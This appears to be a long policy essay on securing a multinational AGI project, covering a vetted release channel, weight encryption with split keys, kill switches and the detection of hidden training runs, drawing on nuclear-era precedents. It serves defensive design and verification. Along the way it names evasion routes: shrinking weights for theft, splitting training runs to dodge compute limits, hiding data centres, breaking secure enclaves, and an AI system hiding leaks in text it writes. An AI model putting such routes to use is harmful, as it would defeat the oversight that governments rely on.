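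These scientists had an interest in keeping their letters private, and they didn't say how many people had resigned. But the Commission's security director also recommended against censorship. He pointed out that people would go home knowing everything the censor had cut, and that the military wasn't censoring personal mail even at the front in Korea. He preferred training, with an open-book security test that everyone had to repeat until they scored 100%.

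A project can also lose existing staff because of suspicion. Kassimeris and Price found that MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for several years after his arrest, and that tighter vetting forced some scientists out of secret work. MI5 investigated Peierls more than once, although an earlier check of his mail had turned up nothing. Kassimeris and Price document harm to careers and reputations but don't measure how much research Britain lost.

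The evidence on how isolation affects the speed of research is even weaker. Los Alamos built a bomb in little more than two years, so isolation doesn't make fast work impossible. But it also had wartime funding, an extraordinary staff and free discussion within the laboratory, and without a similar laboratory that wasn't isolated, we can't tell whether isolation helped or slowed the work. The founders of an AI project could at least test the effect on recruitment before building anything, by offering the same jobs under different rules and counting how many people accepted.

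## Building the single vetted channel

Researchers on a closed site would still need to read new papers, install software and write to their families, and the project would want to publish some of its results. Bostrom proposed a single, closely vetted channel through which everything would enter or leave, with somebody reviewing every item. He describes it in little more than a clause of his book, so the founders would have to write the rules themselves.

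### Why a slow connection is not enough

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it out would take about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second, or about five and a half years if the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day.

A thief could shorten this time by rounding the weights. Engineers often store each weight in half a byte to make a model cheaper to run, and the model usually loses little of its ability. The rounded file would be 0.5 terabytes, and a thief could send it out in about 16 months at the slower rate or in under five days at the faster one. The project should base its limit on this smaller file.

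A page describing a training method is about 3,000 bytes and could be sent under either limit in less than a second, so only human reviewers can protect the methods.

Human review also makes the channel much narrower than the hardware does. A gigabyte of text is about 333,000 pages. Ten reviewers who each read 60 pages a day would get through 600 pages, or 1.8 megabytes. At that rate the full set of weights would take about 3,000 years to leave, and reviewers would surely notice the pages of meaningless numbers. Reviewers' time would limit the channel, so most of its rules have to cover how that time is used.

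### From submission to release

In June 2009, a British and a Norwegian team rehearsed a small version of such a channel. As Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) told a nuclear treaty conference, they wanted to learn how foreign inspectors could watch a country dismantle a nuclear weapon without finding out how to build one. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power called Torland, and the British played the inspectors.

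The inspectors gave up their phones and watches before entering the secure area. They could write only in numbered notepads, which the hosts issued at the entrance, collected at the exit and read in full. The two teams held the measurement data jointly until the hosts released it to an office outside the secure area, where the inspectors could work with few restrictions.

An AI project could copy most of this. A researcher would submit an item on a terminal inside the site, stating who should receive it, why, and which secrets it came close to. Only people could submit items. If an AI system had written the text, a named researcher would have to take responsibility for it, in case the system was trying to leak information.

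The project would then choose reviewers at random, so that authors couldn't pick their friends. For a technical item, one reviewer should know the subject well and another should come from a different member country than the author. Both would have to approve the item. If each reviewer misses 20% of leaks, two who work independently will both miss 4%. But if each also wrongly refuses 10% of harmless items, the pair will refuse 19% of them. A third reviewer would cut the missed leaks to 0.8% but raise the wrongful refusals to 27%, which is probably worthwhile only for the most sensitive items.

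No project has tried this, so the times below are only a plausible starting point.

| Item | Reviewers | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Family letter | One trained reader | One day |
| Question to a supplier | One engineer, one security officer | One day |
| Research paper or test results | Two specialists from different countries | Two weeks |
| Training code or details of a current method | Three reviewers, then a committee of members | One month |
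| Emergency warning | Two duty officers | 15 minutes |

If the reviewers miss a deadline, the item should go straight to the person in charge of the channel. Releasing it automatically would reward anyone who swamped the reviewers, and leaving it in the queue would hide the delay.

The reviewers need written rules because people who have to improvise tend to refuse. In a second exercise, in December 2010, the British hosts had instructions to put security first. They withheld the building plans and described the site ambiguously. The Norwegian inspectors left without a clear idea of what the building was for and couldn't plan a proper inspection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, recommends agreeing on procedures in advance and asking why each piece of information is "classified" or "sensitive". A reviewer who refuses an item should similarly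 have to name the rule it broke and tell the author what to cut.

Reviewers also have to keep track of what they have already released. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that answers to separate requests can become sensitive when combined. One paper might mention the number of chips in a training run, another its length, and a third how busy the chips were. Anyone who read all three could work out how many FLOP the run used. The 2010 paper suggests that hosts agree to requests only "in principle" until they have seen them all. A laboratory that publishes for years can't wait that long, so its reviewers would need to search earlier releases before approving a new one.

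Each approved item would get a number and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. A machine at the exit would check the fingerprint so the author couldn't swap files after approval. At least two member governments should keep copies of the log, including refused items and the reasons for refusal.

A letter that looks innocent can contain a hidden message. An author who chooses between two synonyms in 50 places can encode 50 bits, enough to spell a ten-letter word. Reviewers could destroy such messages by rewording the text, though few people would accept this in letters to their families.

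An author could appeal a refusal to a small panel that had not reviewed the item, and the panel would have to decide within a week. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a dangerous flaw in software that hospitals use, two duty officers from different countries could release a warning at once if the situation was on a list that the members had agreed on. Other reviewers would check the warning the next day. The list should be short so that researchers can't describe every urgent paper as an emergency.

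Complaints about the director need a separate route, because the director could otherwise suppress them. The project could let staff send sealed messages to an outside inspector with full clearance. The log would record that a message was sent, but not its contents.

### Papers, code and data coming in

Incoming files can be much larger than outgoing ones because the project can receive them through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. No one can use that connection to send a stolen model out.

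Requests for papers carry information out, because an observer who saw them would learn what the researchers were working on. The project could avoid this by copying whole public archives every night and letting staff search the copies internally. That would bring in far more than anyone needed, but text takes up little space.

Code is more dangerous because it runs. A malicious program could look for secrets and hide them in files that staff later submitted for release, or it could sabotage a training run. Reviewers could build each program from its source and watch it run on a separate machine before admitting it, but they could not do this for every update, since modern AI software depends on hundreds of packages that change constantly. A project would probably freeze its versions and update them every month or so, with a faster route for security fixes. Its researchers would often have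 older tools than their competitors.

Training datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. Reviewers would have to record where each dataset came from, examine samples of it, and train small models on it to look for odd behaviour. A carefully hidden set of false examples could still get through.

### What could be released

The reviewers would also need to know which kinds of research they could usually release. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider a similar problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether working with a rival on a subject would advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

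They apply these four criteria to four areas of safety work and judge that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluation. The differences within each area are at least as useful to a reviewer as the differences between areas.

| Area | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | Details of chips and of data-centre security |
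| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, general standards for protecting weights | Detailed practice in national security work |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | Computing time, details of national computer systems |
| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of cyberattack skills, ways to draw out a model's best performance |

Evaluation research is hard to vet because a good test can also guide someone who wants to build the capability it measures. Evaluators also try to find the limits of what a model can do, and the techniques they use may improve it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved a model's results on many tasks. A reviewer in an isolated project might have released that instruction as a harmless note about testing.

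Safety methods can have the same effect. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models behave well, but this also makes them more useful. Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record common knowledge, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may shape them to their own advantage.

Permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, were easier to share. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon, and both countries were safer if both had them. A project's reviewers could look for AI safety methods with these two properties.

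The four criteria are sensible, but the ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested. The ratings also deal with joint research between rivals, where each side chooses what to bring. Publishing a result gives it to everyone, including criminals, so some items safe to discuss with a foreign government would be unsafe to publish.

### Answering yes or no about a secret

Sometimes outsiders need one fact about a secret object and nothing more. The British and Norwegian teams built a device for this called an information barrier. It measures the gamma radiation from a sealed container and compares it with the type of material the host has declared. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means there is too little or none. The device then deletes the measurements.

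The 2009 exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the device confirmed the cobalt's presence all four times. By 2015 a later version could check real plutonium in a laboratory. It showed whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold without revealing the ratio itself, which a host might consider secret.

Both sides must trust the device for its coloured light to be convincing. The two countries therefore designed it together from ordinary electronic parts, and the inspectors could ask the host to swap components so that the inspectors could take the originals apart. Even so, the 2015 paper describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections.

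A joint AI project could give similar answers to members whose citizens never entered the weight enclave. A jointly built machine could check whether the model in use had the same fingerprint as the one the evaluators tested, and show a green light if it did. It could also report whether a model had scored below an agreed limit on a dangerous test, without revealing the questions or the score.

Members would have to agree on the questions beforehand, because an inspector who could choose a new threshold after each answer could halve the range in which the secret number might lie each time. Ten answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

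The device also can't verify that the host has presented the right object. The teams in Norway could follow a container through every stage of dismantling, but they couldn't prove that it had held a genuine weapon at the start, which they called the initialisation problem. Similarly, a matching fingerprint proves that the evaluators tested this model, but it doesn't rule out the host having a better one elsewhere.

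### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain and the United States have tried several ways of sharing nuclear secrets since 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed by Roosevelt and Churchill, access depended on a person's job and subject. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists in the two countries working on the same part of the research could share everything about it. The committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information about the design and running of large plants. Neither government could pass any of this information to a third country without the other's consent.

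The committee, which also settled disputes about what the agreement meant, had three American members, two British and one Canadian. One of the Americans, James Conant, had wanted to keep the British out.

The arrangement broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a short statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the argument that followed. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant giving Britain plant designs.

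The Quebec Agreement had also promised "full and effective collaboration", but set different rules for research and for large plants. The 1945 statement left these rules out, so each government could interpret the statement as it liked. The reviewers of an AI project would face the same difficulty if their rules promised members "appropriate access" without specifying what they could access.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which severely restricted sharing. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the two countries could no longer exchange nuclear information, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. But Arneson reports that the United States reopened negotiations in 1947 because it needed more uranium ore, and half of the ore was going to Britain under a temporary arrangement. By January 1948 the countries had a new understanding. They exchanged information in nine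 areas as far as their laws allowed, though Britain still received less than it wanted.

The terms of the exchange were also unclear. When a member of Parliament asked in 1950 which agreements governed it, a minister answered that there was no formal agreement, only arrangements that the policy committee made from time to time. Another member called this "utterly inadequate" (Hansard, 1950).

A limited agreement followed in 1955. The fuller agreement of 1958, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes*, is still the basis of the exchange. Each country decides whether sharing would put its security at unreasonable risk, and the sender may specify which kinds of people can see what it sends. The two governments follow agreed classification policies. After the first ten years, either could end the exchange of information only at five-year intervals and with a year's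 notice, which protected both from a sudden reversal like that of 1946.

Joint working groups of specialists carry out most of the technical exchange. The Federation of American Scientists lists groups on 15 subjects, from warhead physics to accident response, and a parliamentary answer in Hansard (2003) lists 12 that had met since 1997. The groups have lasted for decades, but their members come from two close allies that both already have nuclear weapons. The 1958 agreement refers to the substantial progress both had made in developing them. A member of an AI project with no secrets to offer in return might wait much longer for access.

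### Laboratories in rival countries

American weapons laboratories also worked with Chinese laboratories from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005. Scientists collaborated on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security guidelines beforehand and discussed general techniques but not their own weapon designs.

This worked best where both governments feared the same thing, such as terrorists stealing plutonium. For an AI project, sharing methods for stopping criminals from misusing older models would probably be easier than sharing anything about its newest model.

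The Chinese exchange ended the same year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A channel to a rival can therefore close for political reasons even if its reviewers have done nothing wrong. A complete log would help the reviewers show what they had and hadn't released, though it might not persuade a hostile politician.

### How the channel could fail

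Backlog is the easiest failure to predict. Suppose 200 researchers each submit two items a week, and two reviewers each spend an hour on every item. Reviewing would then take 800 hours a week. If a reviewer can read carefully for 30 hours a week, the project needs 27 reviewers to keep up. With 25, it would clear 375 of the 400 items each week, and after 50 weeks it would have 1,250 waiting, more than three weeks of work.

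The project also needs more reviewers than the average workload requires, because items arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to decision is the average reviewing time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If reviewing an item takes an hour on average, the average decision takes five hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 20 hours at 95%. To keep its reviewers at 80%, the project in this example would need 34 of them, about one for every six researchers.

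Directors should watch the number of submissions as well as the waiting time. If researchers give up on the channel, the queue gets shorter and the figures look better.

Reviewers who don't understand the work are harder to detect, because they may still work quickly. Some will refuse anything unfamiliar, and others will approve whatever looks boring. The project could slip test items into the queue, some harmless and some containing a known secret, and count the mistakes. Good reviewers would be scarce, because the project would most want the people who know the methods best to do research. Norway and the United Kingdom had a similar problem in 2009. The Norwegian hosts had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help with the technical work, and some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

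The teams in that exercise also became friendlier over the week. This built trust, but Norway and the United Kingdom note that hosts and inspectors need to keep some professional distance. On a closed site, where reviewers and researchers might eat together for years, reviewers would probably need to change posts regularly.

A reviewer may also favour a particular government by delaying a rival member's papers or passing on what they contain. If reviewers refuse 30 of 100 papers from one country's scientists and only 10 of 100 from another's, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the first group may work on more sensitive subjects. A fairer test would be to give the same papers, with the authors' names removed, to two sets of reviewers.

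Bypassing the official channel is the most dangerous failure because the log does not record it. The spies at Los Alamos avoided the censors by passing secrets in person. Honest people also find ways round a slow system, perhaps by asking a visiting official to carry a message. The project may learn of a bypass only when an outsider knows something that nobody released. It could make detection easier by keeping the official channel fast for harmless messages, so that staff have no innocent reason to avoid it.

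The loss of outside criticism takes longest to notice. Researchers who publish learn from strangers who find their mistakes, and inside the project they would lose many of these critics. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, ahead of Britain. An isolated team might spend months on an idea that somebody elsewhere had already disproved, or trust a safety test with an obvious flaw. To check for such mistakes, the project could bring in new experts every year and count the serious errors they found in their first few weeks. It could also publish a version of a problem that used only a small, old model, and see whether outsiders solved it differently.

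### One channel or several

The 1958 working groups suggest an alternative to Bostrom's single channel. Each subject or member country could have its own channel. Specialists would then review work they understood, and trouble in one channel wouldn't stop the others.

But with several channels, secrets can more easily escape in pieces, because each set of reviewers sees only part of what leaves, and a spy gets more attempts. If a harmful item has an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewers in each channel, a spy who tried all 12 channels would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). National channels would be worse, because each government would in effect decide what its own citizens could send home.

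A single channel is risky because whoever runs it can see all the project's correspondence and stop any of it. A member that put one of its own people in charge would gain a great deal of power over the others.

A better design would have one physical exit and one log, with separate panels of specialists reviewing the items. An item that one panel had refused couldn't go to another without the second panel knowing about the refusal. The head of the channel should serve a short term and have a deputy from a different country, and neither should be able to change the log alone. The project would still need a few people who review items from every subject to catch secrets being released in pieces. They would know almost as much as the director, so they would need the most careful vetting on the site.

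## Stopping members from taking the model or building a rival

Vetting and careful review protect a joint project from spies, but they wouldn't stop a member government from sending soldiers into a data centre on its own territory and taking the finished model. A government could also stay in the project while secretly training its own model elsewhere. Governments would be most tempted to do either when the project was close to success.

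### Nine pieces of one key

The proposal MacAskill wrote for Forethought has the most detailed plan against seizure. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key. Six of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. MacAskill worries most that the United States, which would host half the project's computing power, might take over the data centres after AGI arrived.

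Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests in a footnote using secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, to share the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, someone could draw a straight line on a graph that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The line reaches heights of 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One person can't, because a line through a single point could start at any height.

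To require six people, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock, so that even five people together learn nothing about the secret.

It would make sense for the founders to encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves, rather than split the weights. Each piece of a split secret is as large as the whole secret, so splitting a 2-terabyte model would give every founder another 2 terabytes to guard. With a typical key, each piece would be only 32 bytes. The founders could store the encrypted model almost anywhere.

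If each of the nine founders holds an equal piece of the key and any six pieces unlock the model, four founders can keep it locked by refusing to take part. This matches the founders' consent rule in MacAskill's voting system, but his system also lets the United States block any major decision by itself. With equal pieces, six other founders could unlock the model without American agreement. The project could prevent this by first splitting the key into two parts, both needed to unlock the model. The United States would keep one part, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five of them could rebuild it. However, if the United States destroyed its part and no other copy existed, the model would be lost for good.

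If a foreign intelligence service has an independent 20% chance of stealing each of the nine equal pieces, it has only about a 0.3% chance of getting six or more. But founders can lose their pieces, or refuse to use them after a quarrel. If each founder has an independent 20% chance of doing either, the project has an 8.6% chance of being left with fewer than six.

| Pieces needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few remain |
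|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |

The 0.3% estimate is probably too low, because the thefts would not be fully independent. Nine governments might buy their secure storage from the same few companies. A 5% chance of a flaw that opened every device would put the risk of losing the key above 5%, however the founders had divided it.

A founder that tried to steal the model would also have an advantage, because it already has one piece and needs only five more. This raises its chance of success to 1.0% on the same assumptions. The five founders in the Five Eyes alliance, whose intelligence services work closely together, would need only one more piece, from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The United States could put pressure on any of these four, since they all rely on it for protection.

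The founders could make slow theft harder by issuing new pieces of the same key every year, which wouldn't combine with the old ones. A thief would then have to collect six pieces within a single year. If the 20% risk were spread evenly over five years, the chance of success would fall to about three in a million. A flaw in everyone's devices would still defeat this protection.

Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy. NIST describes methods that let several parties generate a key together, and later use it, without putting the whole key in one place. In January, NIST (2026) invited cryptographers to submit such methods as reference material. It was still hearing preview talks about them in October, so the founders would have no finished recommendations to follow. This is a fairly small problem because the basic mathematics is decades old, but protecting the model after the founders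 have unlocked it is much harder.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights before they can use them. The weights would therefore be decrypted for weeks or months during training, and almost all the time once people relied on the finished model every day. The split key would be most useful for a model in storage, such as one the members had judged too dangerous to use. A host that wanted a working model could wait until the other founders helped decrypt it, then seize the building.

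Homomorphic encryption lets computers do some calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is extremely slow. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), existing tools are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be at least ten thousand times larger.

The project could instead divide the model between countries. A model processes each request through a series of layers, so the host could run most of them while another member ran the rest. If the host seized the part it ran, it would have an incomplete model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that attackers can try to reconstruct missing layers, or train a substitute to imitate the model's answers. A host with most of the weights and thousands of chips would be well equipped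 to do both.

Protected chips look more promising. A trusted execution environment is a closed-off area of a chip that decrypts data internally and runs only approved programs. It should stop even the machine's owner from seeing what is inside. Nvidia's H100 chips already have a version of this.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used such an environment to test a model. They put the model and a set of biology questions inside, so that the institute couldn't see the weights and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. Once set up, the test took less than two hours. However, the model was GPT-2, a small one from 2019, and both it and the questions were already public. The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on how to run such a test, but not that the chips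 could resist a government determined to break into them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that trusted execution environments would need another one to four years of work, and doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. They could then fake the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host government would have.

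In 2026, protected hardware can make theft harder for a dishonest administrator or an ordinary hacker, but the founders couldn't rely on it to stop the host. Scher and Thiergart hope for a stronger design, a sealed box that holds the AI chip and a small security processor and destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could develop one version in a year or two and fit it to existing chips in about another year. All nine founders would have to be confident that nobody had built a secret weakness into the box.

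MacAskill also wants the project to train the AI not to be loyal to any one country. This might make a seized model less useful at first, but a host with the unlocked weights could probably train the restriction away.

### Switching off the data centres

MacAskill would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches, so that a country that seized a data centre it hosted would be unable to use the chips.

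He doesn't say whether one leader could use a switch without the others. If one could, a hacker could stop the project by getting into just one of the nine offices. If each switch had a 2% chance of misuse in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 17%. The founders could require three leaders to act together, but the host's engineers might disconnect the switch before three leaders agreed.

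It would be safer if the chips stopped working by default. Under Bostrom's plan, American data centres would shut down unless foreign governments kept sending coded messages. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar scheme, in which licences let a chip run for a fixed time or number of operations. They think developers might add these licences to existing chips through software updates within one to three years. But they consider the licences very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state unless the members also install cameras or other ways of detecting it.

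MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to give foreign leaders a switch. Forethought mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its share if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. This would be easier to accept because it would restrain the United States less. If the other eight founders destroyed all their chips, the United States would still have half the computing power, and a month-long training run would take two months.

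Kill switches are also useless against a model that has already been stolen, and a thief would need little hardware to run it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more chips. Serving millions of people takes many more, but almost any government could obtain 64.

### What Urenco shared and what it sealed

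The members could reduce the danger by limiting how many parties hold the model. *Sovereign by necessity* distinguishes depending on a foreign-run service from having a model that a country can run itself. Belfield considers both options for an allied project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. People in member countries could send requests directly to a central model, or the project could give the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it to local needs and sell access. Members could be cut off from a central service, but licensing would create more copies to steal.

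Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, has dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop enrichment together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the more common, heavier ones. Power stations need uranium with only a few per cent of the lighter atoms and bombs need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. A country that learned to make them could therefore enrich uranium for a bomb.

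The British, Dutch and German governments supervise Urenco through a joint committee that decides unanimously. Electricity companies around the world buy its enriched uranium without learning anything about its centrifuges. Members of an AI project could likewise use a central model without learning how it was built.

Urenco's secrets leaked within a few years. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant, where he helped translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge. His colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer, became suspicious and reported him. The company moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts.

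Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan learned a German design while working for a subcontractor in the Netherlands, so West Germany could have lost it even with perfect security at home. In a joint AI project, algorithmic insights would likewise be only as safe as the weakest security in any member country, including at contractors.

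Urenco's owners guarded the technology more tightly when they expanded. The centrifuges for the plants in New Mexico and southern France, which opened around 2010, came as "black boxes". The operators could run them and sell the enriched uranium, but they had no access to the design. The manufacturer's specialists assembled and installed the machines. France got no more access than this, even though its state-controlled nuclear company had bought half of the manufacturer.

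An AI project could give its licensed organisations sealed cabinets of chips with the model inside. This would be riskier than supplying sealed centrifuges, because anyone who got the weights out of a cabinet could run the model the same day. Someone who opened a centrifuge would still have to make thousands of precise copies, which took Pakistan several years even with stolen designs. The model's answers are also riskier to supply than enriched uranium, because customers can use them to train an imitation but can't learn to build a centrifuge from the uranium.

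### Owning the dangerous work in common

Protecting the model perfectly wouldn't stop a member from building another. American officials faced this problem in 1946, when they expected other countries to work out how to make an atomic bomb.

A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, asked a group of advisers to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. In a report published that March, the group doubted that inspectors could adequately police national nuclear plants. A plant that made reactor fuel could also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions as well as count the uranium.

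The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It would control the world's uranium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work themselves, such as research with small reactors. Because no country would be allowed its own enrichment plant, finding one would give inspectors an early and reliable warning, whatever the plant was for. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want AI inspections to give similar warnings, and cite the report as an earlier discussion of the idea.

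The advisers also wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage. Other countries would have plants of their own nearby and time to respond. This might work less well for AI, because a country that seized one data centre might get the whole model, whereas seizing one enrichment plant would give it only that plant's output.

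President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted that punishment for violators be guaranteed, so no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working.

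The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons immediately and require countries to destroy existing bombs within three months, with controls to follow. He also refused to give up the veto, the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where the United States could usually win a vote. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have left the Americans without bombs before they could check what the Soviet Union was building.

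At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the negotiations gradually ended without agreement. The plan may never have had a chance, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

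An exclusive AI project would revive both disputes. Rivals would have to stop training frontier models while the United States still had the best ones, and they would want proof that it was sharing control before they stopped. MacAskill's draft would punish violators by shutting them out of the AI trade, but its voting rules would let the United States block any action against itself, in effect preserving a power that Baruch wanted every country to give up.

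### A limit on training outside the project

The ban needs a measurable definition of a rival project. In MacAskill's draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval. They would also have to let inspectors check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. Non-members would have to respect the same limit to stay in good standing.

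The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's 10²⁴. It is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and perhaps half that of the largest training runs in mid-2026, so companies in member countries could have continued to develop models close to the frontier.

A government could try to get round the limit by splitting one long training run into several short ones. It might train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stop, and use the result as the starting point for a "new" model. Inspectors could guard against this by checking that each new model started from random numbers. For models built on earlier ones, inspectors would have to add up all the computing used since the first. A limit on training also doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model a country runs, and many copies could do a lot of research.

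### Finding a hidden training run

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect forbidden training or unregistered data centres. Countries can use some of these methods without anyone's permission, such as taking satellite images or studying customs records. Visits to data centres and chip factories need the host country's consent. The remaining methods depend on chips with special features, which manufacturers would have to agree to build.

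Scher and Thiergart rated many of these methods for readiness. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, including the time needed to design and introduce the method.

| Method | Rating | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
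| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for new data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that prove their location by signal timing | High | 2–4 years |
| Recognising training from power use alone | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network use with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
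| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips in tamper-proof boxes with a security processor | Medium | 2–5 years |

Governments shouldn't put too much weight on these ratings. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them and assume that countries would act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates also date from November 2024, and work that hasn't been funded in the two years since is no closer to completion. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that even a purely American project develop verification technology in case it later needs an agreement with its rivals.

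Chip tracking would begin at the factories, because fewer than 20 of them make the most advanced chips. Each chip would get an identity number, and every sale would go into a register. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to find. Servers in known places could also check roughly where new chips are by sending them signals and timing the replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through a cable in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a machine elsewhere.

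Electricity records are a good way to choose which places to inspect, because large data centres use enough power to attract attention, but they are poor proof of what happens inside them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 13 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that some 500 data centres worldwide already used more than 10 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could also build a data centre inside a power station or release its heat into a lake to avoid detection.

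Inspectors at a known data centre can count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, is a precedent: it allowed Russia and the United States 18 inspections a year. Inspecting chips is harder than counting warheads because inspectors also need to know what the chips have been used for, and chips training a secret model look just like chips answering customers' questions.

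Inspectors could measure how much power the chips use, which often differs between training and answering questions. A government could disguise training by doing it a little less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the software for a short time while they record the pattern of power and network use for each approved task. They could leave the building afterward and watch only for departures from those patterns. These inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site and limit contact with home for a while, like the project's own researchers.

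Limits on the connections between chips would reveal less. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a group of chips that answers questions only needs to receive and send text. Inspectors could check that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best choices if countries need an agreement soon, because it works with existing chips and reveals no software. The slow connections would prevent some permitted work, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limits useless.

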